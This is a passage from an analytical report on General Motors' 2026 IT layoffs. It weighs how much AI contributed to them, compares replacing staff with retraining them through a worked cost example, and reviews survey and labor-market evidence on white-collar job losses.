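Code also only partly determines how the car drives. *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the driving software learns largely by self-play, in which copies of the software control both a merging car and the traffic around it. The trained model's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, with or without AI help.

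*GM's CEO* (South, 2026), an article for investors, rightly limits the figure to the autonomy team and notes that the software is not yet in customers' cars, but its full headline claims that humans aren't coding self-driving cars anymore. Engineers still have to decide what the software should do, check the code AI has written and work out why a simulated car braked too late.

A 90% share of the code also does not mean that GM needs 90% fewer programmers. If engineers used to spend 30% of their time writing code and AI took over nine-tenths of that, it would save 27% of their time. If they then had to spend an extra 10% of their original hours checking AI's code, the net saving would be 17%, enough for each engineer to do about 20% more work. The saving would be larger if AI also did much of the testing and debugging. GM could use the time saved to employ fewer people or to finish the software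 sooner. Barra did not say in her opening remarks that the team had become smaller.

### Why driving code says little about IT

The Next Web wrote that the 90% figure "partly explains" why GM needs fewer traditional IT workers, but it did not show that AI was writing a similar share of the IT department's code. The engineers Barra described work on a future product, under the vice president of autonomous vehicles. GM has not published a similar figure for dealer systems, payroll or factory software.

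The autonomy team also has an unusually good way to check AI's work. Barra said its simulator could reproduce roughly 100 years of human driving every day. An agent can change the code and run it through thousands of traffic situations, and the results show within hours whether the simulated car hit anything. By October GM was citing more than 3 billion simulated miles a day. A car driven nonstop at 60 miles an hour for 100 years would cover only about 53 million miles, so either the two figures measure different things or the system had grown enormously.

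An error in a dealer ordering system can be harder to catch. Suppose AI rewrites the part that calculates discounts and applies one of them twice for dealers who have recently changed owners. The program runs normally, and GM may not find the mistake until its accountants notice that the company has been selling parts too cheaply. GM could test for that case only if someone knew it existed, and in old systems the rules are often found only in the code and in the memories of the people who maintain it.

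Much IT work also involves little programming. Staff decide who may see personnel records, negotiate with software suppliers and restore a factory's network when it fails. AI can help with all of these tasks, but the share of driving code it writes is a poor guide to how much.

In some ways, though, IT should be easier to automate. A program that produces a weekly sales report is usually much simpler than one that steers a car, and a mistake in it does not injure anyone. A company willing to let AI write driving software would probably let it write reporting software too. Coding agents have also improved quickly, and by late 2026 they can often complete long programming tasks with little help. That makes it more plausible that GM can run its systems with fewer programmers in the future, but it does not show what GM's IT department was doing with AI in the spring, when managers were choosing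 whom to dismiss.

### AI in design and simulation

GM has published more about AI in vehicle design than about AI in its internal systems. It has given these examples of how much time new tools save:

| Task | Before | With the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a sketch into a high-quality animation | several months | less than a day |
| Checking how a design change affects air resistance | about two weeks | about a minute |
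| Simulating whether a roof withstands being crushed | 8 to 40 hours | less than 5 minutes |

The animation is the clearest case of AI reducing the labor needed. Daniel Shapiro, a GM designer, fed hand-drawn views of a Chevrolet concept into an AI tool and used written instructions to produce images and then a short film. In an article on its news site, GM (2026) quoted him as saying such a film used to take "multiple teams multiple months of work". One designer can now make one without much skill in 3D graphics. Shapiro added that AI "isn't a one‑click solution" and that designers often have to work against it to get the result they want.

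If GM wanted only as many animations as before, it would need far fewer people to make them, but it may want many more. Shapiro said designers now explore dozens of variations of an idea where they once had to commit to one path. GM presents the tools as a way to help its designers, and its article does not mention job losses.

In the wind tunnel example, AI mostly saves waiting time. Designers used to send a car's shape to engineers, who calculated the air resistance on a computer and replied days or weeks later. By then the designers had often changed the shape, so some of the work was wasted. GM's research staff trained an AI model on the results of earlier calculations. The model estimates the resistance almost instantly in the program designers use to sculpt the car, so a designer and an engineer can adjust the roofline together and see the effect.

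Similarly, nobody had to watch a roof simulation for the 40 hours it could take. With the faster method, an engineer can test many more roofs, but the time needed to think of a better one has not fallen nearly as much. GM (2026) said in June that physical testing "remains essential" and that simulation makes it more targeted.

These tools are related to the IT department's work, since IT staff were building aerodynamic simulations for engineers in 2013. If GM's researchers now build better ones, the company may need fewer IT staff to maintain the old software. But GM credits the AI wind tunnel to its research and development laboratory and has not said whether the IT department still had a team doing similar work.

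The battery simulations are an even weaker reason to expect job losses. GM told Lichtenberg that it had simulated more than 300,000 designs for its next electric-vehicle battery before building a cell, using 300 million hours of processor time, or about 1,000 hours per design. GM could never have employed enough people to build and test 300,000 batteries by hand, so most of this work would not have been done without computers.

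### Could GM halve development time?

GM hopes these tools will help it develop a vehicle in about two years instead of four or five. Anderson had set that goal before the IT layoffs. In TechCrunch's October 2025 article *GM’s under-the-hood overhaul puts AI and automated driving at the center*, he said that developing a vehicle platform took four to five years and that he would like to get it "closer to two".

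The electric GMC Hummer went from first designs to showrooms in two years, according to AI Nexus Daily's *General Motors Is Cutting Its Development Cycles in Half* (2026), which credits detailed simulations of how the vehicle would behave on different roads and in different weather. GM began delivering the Hummer in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, so the generative AI tools of 2026 can't be the reason it was developed so quickly. Anderson said "We're not there yet, but give us a minute" about GM's goal of extending the two-year schedule to the rest of its vehicles.

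By October 2026 GM's executives were more confident. They said AI would cut development time in half (Feder, 2026, *GM Is Building New V8s, EVs, and Self-Driving Cars at Once*). As evidence, GM pointed to the new battery, which went from a first concept for the pack to formal approval in one month. That is fast, but approval comes early in the process, and GM does not expect to produce the battery in volume until 2028. GM still has to show that the cells last and that it can make them cheaply.

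Halving the time would not necessarily halve the work. Much of GM's plan is to let designers, software engineers and factory planners work on a vehicle at the same time instead of one after another. If 1,000 people work for two years and another 1,000 then take over for two more, the project takes four years and GM pays for 4,000 years of labor. Starting all 2,000 people together would cut the project to two years, but GM would pay for the same amount of labor.

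Better simulation can also save labor because engineers who find a fault early have less to redo. Jason Fischer, who leads GM's push to use AI in engineering, showed Lichtenberg a digital car that slid off a course marked with cones until engineers adjusted it. He said the same work would take months with a real car. But GM could use the time saved to develop more models, and these plans did not require it to dismiss people who ran its internal systems.

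### How much AI did the IT department use?

There is little public evidence about the use of AI inside GM's IT department. CBT News reported that a GM team in Silicon Valley was introducing generative AI coding tools, helping other divisions set up their own AI work and negotiating contracts with suppliers. The outlet did not report how many IT employees used the tools. GM's chief data and analytics officer has described using generative AI to modernize old code, which is closer to the IT department's work, but GM has not published how many programs it converted or how many hours it saved.

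GM posted the ad for an AI Agent Engineer, whose work would include support-ticket software, only about four weeks before the layoffs. If GM was still recruiting people to build agents, AI had probably not yet taken over most of the support work, though GM may already have had some agents handling support requests and wanted more.

Small teams at GM can produce software quickly. Anderson told Lichtenberg that four people had a prototype voice assistant running in a Cadillac Lyriq about 30 days after he asked for one. But a prototype built for a demonstration doesn't need to be as reliable as a payroll system, which has to pay everyone correctly every time. The example also comes from vehicle software, like most of GM's public evidence about AI.

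The claim that GM wanted different skills has the most support, from both the insider's account and the job ads. Higher productivity probably helped GM manage with fewer people, but only the data scientist's general remark supports that directly. No public evidence shows that AI had taken over most of the dismissed workers' jobs.

### What other companies said

Oracle was much more explicit than GM about AI's role in job cuts. The software company said in its annual filing that adopting AI had contributed to workforce reductions and might do so again, according to a Reuters report cited in *Is AI behind layoffs?* (Pavithran, 2026). Its headcount fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to 31 May 2026.

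A statement in a regulatory filing deserves some weight because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. But "contributed" could mean that AI accounted for 2,000 of the 21,000 jobs or for 20,000. Oracle also had reasons to cut jobs even if AI had not made anyone more productive. It was spending heavily on data centers and still reorganizing after buying Cerner, a health-records company, in 2022.

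Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta employees a different explanation for the company's layoffs. He said they were about capital expenditure (long-term investment in things such as data centers), not AI productivity, according to The Next Web. Meta was cutting 8,000 jobs while spending $135 billion on AI. On this account, spending on AI leaves less money for employees, even if AI does none of their work. But if each job cost Meta $400,000 a year, the cuts would save only $3.2 billion, a little over 2% of what it was spending on AI.

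The Next Web wrote that Zuckerberg's explanation "mirrors GM's approach", but GM had not said that it needed money for AI or what it would do with any savings. In its statement, GM said only that it was transforming its IT department, which is consistent with Oracle's explanation, Meta's, and many that have nothing to do with AI.

### Was AI a pretext?

Critics accuse some companies of "AI washing" their layoffs, which means blaming AI for ordinary cost-cutting. Managers have a motive to do this, because admitting that they hired too many people and that sales then fell short would make them look bad. If they say that AI has made the staff more efficient, the same layoffs look like progress, and investors may raise their estimates of future profits. Critics can also point to companies that announce AI layoffs before they have a working system to do the jobs.

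One reply is that a company can plan for fewer people before AI does their jobs. If managers expect coding agents to save a fifth of programmers' time within a year, they may cut staff early or leave vacancies open. Another reply is that lower costs and AI are not really rival explanations, since cutting costs is one of the main reasons companies buy AI. Both replies are reasonable, but they make it hard to test a company's claim that AI explains its layoffs. The company can cite help it expects from AI later without showing any results, and outsiders have to watch whether it quietly hires people or contractors to do the same work.

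GM had been cutting office jobs for years without AI as an explanation. The Next Web (2026) reported that GM's US salaried workforce had fallen by about 11,000 from a peak of 58,000 in 2022, and that the decline across Detroit's carmakers began before the current wave of AI. On the call where Barra gave the 90% figure, she said GM was working to offset higher costs by "reducing spending in other areas", and Jacobson mentioned "maybe deferring some hiring". Critics could reasonably conclude that GM would have cut some IT jobs in 2026 even without AI.

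It is hard to accuse GM of using AI as an excuse, because its statement on the layoffs never mentioned AI. That explanation reached the public through journalists and one unnamed person, who said there were also other reasons. In her July letter to shareholders, Barra claimed greater operating efficiency but didn't credit AI for it. GM could have used both the statement and the letter to impress investors with a story about AI. The Next Web reported that GM's shares fell 4% after the announcement, though possibly for other reasons.

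On the other hand, AI may have mattered more than GM wanted to admit. GM had reason to be careful, because the United Auto Workers, which represents its factory workers, had filed grievances over the company's growing use of automation, according to Pavithran. GM was insisting that its new robots would work alongside people. Barra has also told high school students that skilled trades may be "a little more AI-proof" than some white-collar jobs, according to Fortune (2026), so she evidently thinks some office work is at risk.

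There is little other evidence for that suspicion. Companies often say little about layoffs, whatever the cause, and GM was just as vague about the skills it wanted and the money it would save. It had also spoken openly about automating programmers' work in another context, when Barra told investors about the autonomy team's code thirteen days before the layoffs.

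## Is replacing staff better than retraining them?

A company that wants more AI skills can hire people who have them or teach the people it already employs. GM was advertising only about 80 IT jobs when it made the cuts, so it probably did not replace most of the people it dismissed. The choice between replacing and retraining mattered mainly for the smaller number of jobs that GM still needed to fill but that now required different skills.

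### The case for replacement

A company can usually get a scarce skill faster by hiring than by retraining. An engineer who has built AI agents can start designing one for GM within weeks. A programmer who has never built one has to learn mostly through practice, and a company with few experts has few people who can supervise that practice.

The National CIO Review defends GM's approach on similar grounds, arguing that companies now want people who can build systems around AI from the start, rather than employees who merely use it. A short course in writing prompts would not prepare someone who maintains accounting software to build such systems. But the argument is weaker for jobs that combine old and new skills, such as the data engineering jobs for which GM wanted experience with both modern cloud platforms and much older tools.

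The results of training are also uncertain. Some employees will learn slowly or dislike the new work, and the company may not find out until it has paid for months of training. It can ask outside candidates about past projects and give them a practical test before hiring them, although people who interview well sometimes disappoint. A company that trains someone may then lose them to a competitor, which can offer higher pay because it did not fund the training.

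### The case for retraining

Existing employees know how the company's systems work and what its data means. Jon Francis, GM's chief data and analytics officer, told CDO Magazine that "AI without data is just smoke in the rearview mirror." Suppose GM wants an agent to tell dealers when a late part will arrive, and its database has three delivery dates for each order. Someone has to know which date the warehouse uses. A new hire can often find out only by asking the person who maintained the old system, whom GM may have just dismissed. The data scientist who told CNBC that AI is no use without knowledge of the business made much the same point.

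Replacement also costs money before the new employee has done any work, because GM has to pay severance and recruit someone. The new employee will then be slow for a while.

Layoffs can also drive away people the company wanted to keep. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a 15-minute online meeting may start looking elsewhere, and those with the most valuable skills will find something first. For example, if 4,500 people remained in GM's IT department, an extra 2% resigned, and replacing each one cost $50,000 in recruitment and lost output, the total cost to GM would be $4.5 million. The employees who stay may also be less willing to write down what they know or help automate their own tasks. GM has not published resignation figures for the department, so outsiders can't tell whether any of this happened.

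### A worked example

Take a programmer who has worked at GM for eight years and earns $120,000 in base pay. Benefits and payroll taxes bring the full cost to $165,000 a year. If GM dismisses this person, it owes four months' pay, or $40,000, and perhaps $4,000 toward health care.

Assume that GM can hire an experienced AI engineer for $150,000 in base pay, or $205,000 in total employment costs. Recruitment costs another $25,000, and the new engineer produces half the normal output for three months while learning GM's systems.

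In this example, GM could instead retrain the programmer, who would work at half output for six months while courses and mentoring cost $15,000. The programmer could then earn $150,000 a year elsewhere, so GM would raise their pay to match. Whether GM retrains or replaces the programmer, a month of lost output would cost it $17,000, roughly what it pays to employ the AI engineer for a month.

| Cost over three years | Dismiss and replace | Retrain |
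|---|---|---|
| Severance and health care payment | $44,000 | none |
| Recruitment | $25,000 | none |
| Courses and mentoring | none | $15,000 |
| Lost output while learning | $25,500 | $51,000 |
| Extra cost of higher pay | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $214,500 | $166,000 |

Retraining is $48,500 cheaper than replacement if the programmer becomes as good at the job as the outsider. In the two and a half years after the training, a fully productive engineer would do work worth about $510,000. If the retrained programmer did 10% less, GM would lose about $51,000 of that work, and replacement would be about $2,500 cheaper. If the programmer did 25% less, GM would lose about $127,500, and replacement would be about $79,000 cheaper.

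The other assumptions matter less. If training took nine months, retraining would save about $15,500 less. Even if GM paid no severance or health care money, retraining would be $4,500 cheaper. If GM did not raise the programmer's pay, retraining would be $148,500 cheaper, but the programmer would have a good reason to leave.

*The Expertise Upheaval* (Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) describes how generative AI is reducing the time people need to master some jobs. A retrained programmer could ask a model to explain an unfamiliar cloud service, and a new hire could ask it to explain GM's old code. Halving both learning periods in the example would save about $15,500 on retraining and $12,750 on replacement, which would barely change the comparison.

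Training may also fail completely. If GM found after six months that the programmer could not do the new job, and then hired the outsider, it would spend $260,500 over the three years. Retraining would have to succeed about half the time to be worth trying on cost alone. GM could improve its odds by first giving volunteers a small project, such as building an agent that sorts support requests, and then offering the full training to those who did well.

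The example leaves out the value of finishing a project sooner. If a new hire could finish an agent three months earlier, and the agent saved GM $20,000 a month, that $60,000 would outweigh the advantage of retraining. But if GM took three months to find an engineer and the engineer took another three to learn its systems, hiring would be no faster than six months of training.

A saving of $48,500 on each of 80 jobs comes to about $3.9 million over three years. That is small for GM as a whole, so managers could reasonably care more about speed and certainty than about cost.

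But if GM doesn't need anyone in the job, dismissing the programmer would save $165,000 a year, or $451,000 over three years after subtracting severance. Retraining could be the better choice only if the company has other work it wants the programmer to do. GM's managers probably made this comparison for most of the jobs they cut.

### Do staff cuts bring better returns from AI?

Gartner, a research company that advises executives on technology, surveyed 350 business executives worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. Their organizations had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents or other advanced automation. Six days before GM's layoffs, Gartner (2026) reported that about 80% of these organizations had cut staff. Those reporting higher returns from the technology were about as likely to have made cuts as those reporting modest or negative returns.

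Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, said that workforce reductions "may create budget room, but they do not create return." The survey supports the narrower conclusion that executives whose companies cut staff did not report better returns. It cannot show what those companies would have earned if they had kept everyone. A company with falling sales, for example, might both cut jobs and get little from its new software.

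The executives also judged their own companies' returns, and one might have included savings on salaries while another counted only new sales. But executives who approved layoffs have reason to describe the results as good, which would tend to make cuts look more profitable than they were. The lack of a connection between cuts and returns is somewhat more convincing given that bias.

A sample of 350 is also too small to rule out a modest effect. If half the executives had reported higher returns, the survey could easily have missed a difference of up to about eight percentage points between the two halves in the share who had cut staff.

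Gartner's published results don't fully support its recommendation. Poitevin said the organizations that improve their returns are those that invest more in skills, jobs and ways for people to direct automated systems. That may be true, but Gartner's announcement gives no figures for it. Gartner also didn't report a comparison between companies that retrained employees and companies that replaced them, which GM would have needed. A better test would follow similar teams inside one company, some retrained and some partly replaced, and compare their output, errors and resignations over several years.

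A company can also combine the two approaches. In a survey of 321 customer service and support leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 85% were giving their human agents broader duties as AI handled more of the simple requests, and 31% had made or were planning AI-related layoffs of frontline staff through the first quarter of 2027. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% were doing or planning both. But a support worker who moves from password resets to harder complaints has less to learn than a payroll programmer who moves to AI engineering.

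Researchers at Harvard University tracked 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and found that the number of junior positions had been falling since 2023 at companies that were integrating AI. With that many firms, chance is an unlikely explanation, but early adopters of AI may differ from other companies in ways that also affect junior jobs. Some may have hired too many graduates during the pandemic, for example. GM, by contrast, dismissed at least one person who had worked there for more than ten years, and the Harvard finding doesn't show whether replacing such experienced staff benefits a company.

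### What training did GM offer?

GM already retrains its factory workers. Its manufacturing chief, Mike Trevorrow, said GM had spent more than $250 million over five years teaching workers to use new technology (Lichtenberg, 2026, *GM just boosted its U.S. manufacturing spend to $6 billion*). That averages about $50 million a year, or about $570 for each of GM's roughly 88,000 hourly workers. GM sets aside part of the budget for each new launch to teach plant workers to use new automation before it starts running.

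On 6 May 2026, five days before the IT layoffs, GM announced it had invested nearly $200 million in skilled trades careers over the previous year. General Motors' *Building what's next* (2026) includes dealership service staff and community training programs in that effort, so not all of the money went to GM's own employees. Trevorrow's total may also include some of this money.

GM has training programs for office and engineering staff too. In its annual report for 2025, General Motors (2026) describes a Technical Education Program, through which employees can earn degrees and certificates that fit the company's strategy. People in some technical jobs can also take courses at its Technical Learning University, an internal training program. GM reports having a curriculum for each functional area, but the report's workforce section does not mention AI courses.

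The Technical Learning University seems to focus on manufacturing. General Motors' page about the program features an engineer who took courses in robotics and programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run factory machines. Those courses would help someone keep an assembly line running but would be much less useful for building an AI agent that answers payroll questions.

It is unclear whether GM offered its IT staff a structured AI course before May 2026. The two dismissed employees said GM encouraged staff to use AI, but that is much less than training them for a new job. A programmer who wants to become an AI engineer needs time away from normal duties, projects to practice on and some prospect of a job at the end. A university degree could provide part of that, but many part-time master's programs take two years or more. An employee in one of those programs would have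 had to start by about spring 2024 to finish before the layoffs.

GM's IT staff would not have been unusual if they had received no AI training. In one survey, cited in a workforce newsletter from Whiteboard Advisors, 35% of American workers said their employer had not taught them how to use AI. About 90% of respondents said they used AI at work every day, which seems high for the whole workforce. If the survey reached mostly keen users, the share of all workers without training may be larger.

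GM had practical reasons to treat factory workers differently from IT staff. When it installs a robot, it knows which machine nearby workers must learn to operate, while an IT department may change its tools before a long course ends. Unions also represent nearly all of GM's US hourly workers and can press the company over automation. But training helps employees keep their jobs only if the company still has enough work, and it did not protect factory workers from layoffs when demand for electric vehicles fell.

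### What happens to people who lose IT jobs?

Goldman Sachs found that workers who lost their jobs to new technology earned less and had less job security over the following decade than people who had never lost a job, according to Whiteboard Advisors. The job loss may not account for the whole difference, since companies often dismiss people whose skills are already less in demand. It is also uncertain how many of GM's former IT staff lost their jobs because of technology.

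For the programmer in the worked example, a lasting pay cut could cost more than a period of unemployment. If they are unemployed for six months, they lose $60,000 in pay, of which GM's severance replaces $40,000. If they then take a job at 10% less and the difference lasts for the rest of the decade, they lose another $114,000.

The 2026 job market made such a pay cut more likely. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) described a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

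The report attributes the shortfall to weak hiring, with the missing workers "not being hired in the first place." It lists AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. If growth in office jobs would have slowed after 2019 anyway, the true shortfall is smaller than the estimated 1.5 million.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a similar pattern among young workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since 2022, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Broken Rung* (2026). The bank attributed the decline to fewer people moving into work, not to layoffs.

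GM's dismissals do not fit that pattern, because the people who lost their jobs already had careers at the company. An employer that stops recruiting graduates saves money without paying severance or dismissing anyone who knows its systems, but its staff shrinks only as people leave. GM chose the faster, more disruptive method, though it may have used the slower one too, since its known layoffs explain only part of the fall in its salaried headcount since 2023.

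Weak hiring elsewhere still makes it harder for the people GM dismissed to find work. They also had plenty of competition, because other companies had announced job cuts too. The National CIO Review listed Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce among them.

Experienced IT workers should have some advantage over graduates. Fortune (2026) reported that, in an analysis of more than a billion job ads by the consulting firm PwC, even entry-level jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly required skills that beginners lack, such as leadership and critical judgment. A programmer with ten years' experience is more likely to have these skills, but such a job may still pay a beginner's salary.

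Changing occupation would be harder. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new ones over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification. But these figures are a poor guide to the prospects of GM's programmers, because most of the declining jobs are in lower-paid work such as office support and retail. A programmer can look for another programming job without changing occupation.

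The same report found that demand for AI fluency had grown elevenfold since 2022. That should help people who learned to use AI at GM, like the dismissed data scientist, if they can prove their skills to a new employer. Much of what they built is probably confidential, so they may have to describe it without showing code. A certificate or a public project would be easier to check, and GM could have helped by paying for recognized AI qualifications as part of severance.

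After the layoffs, GM and other employers supported RAISE US, a nonprofit retraining effort that started with more than $500 million, as Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* on 25 June. The nonprofit's first partner states were Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, not Texas or Michigan, where most of the people GM had dismissed six weeks earlier worked.
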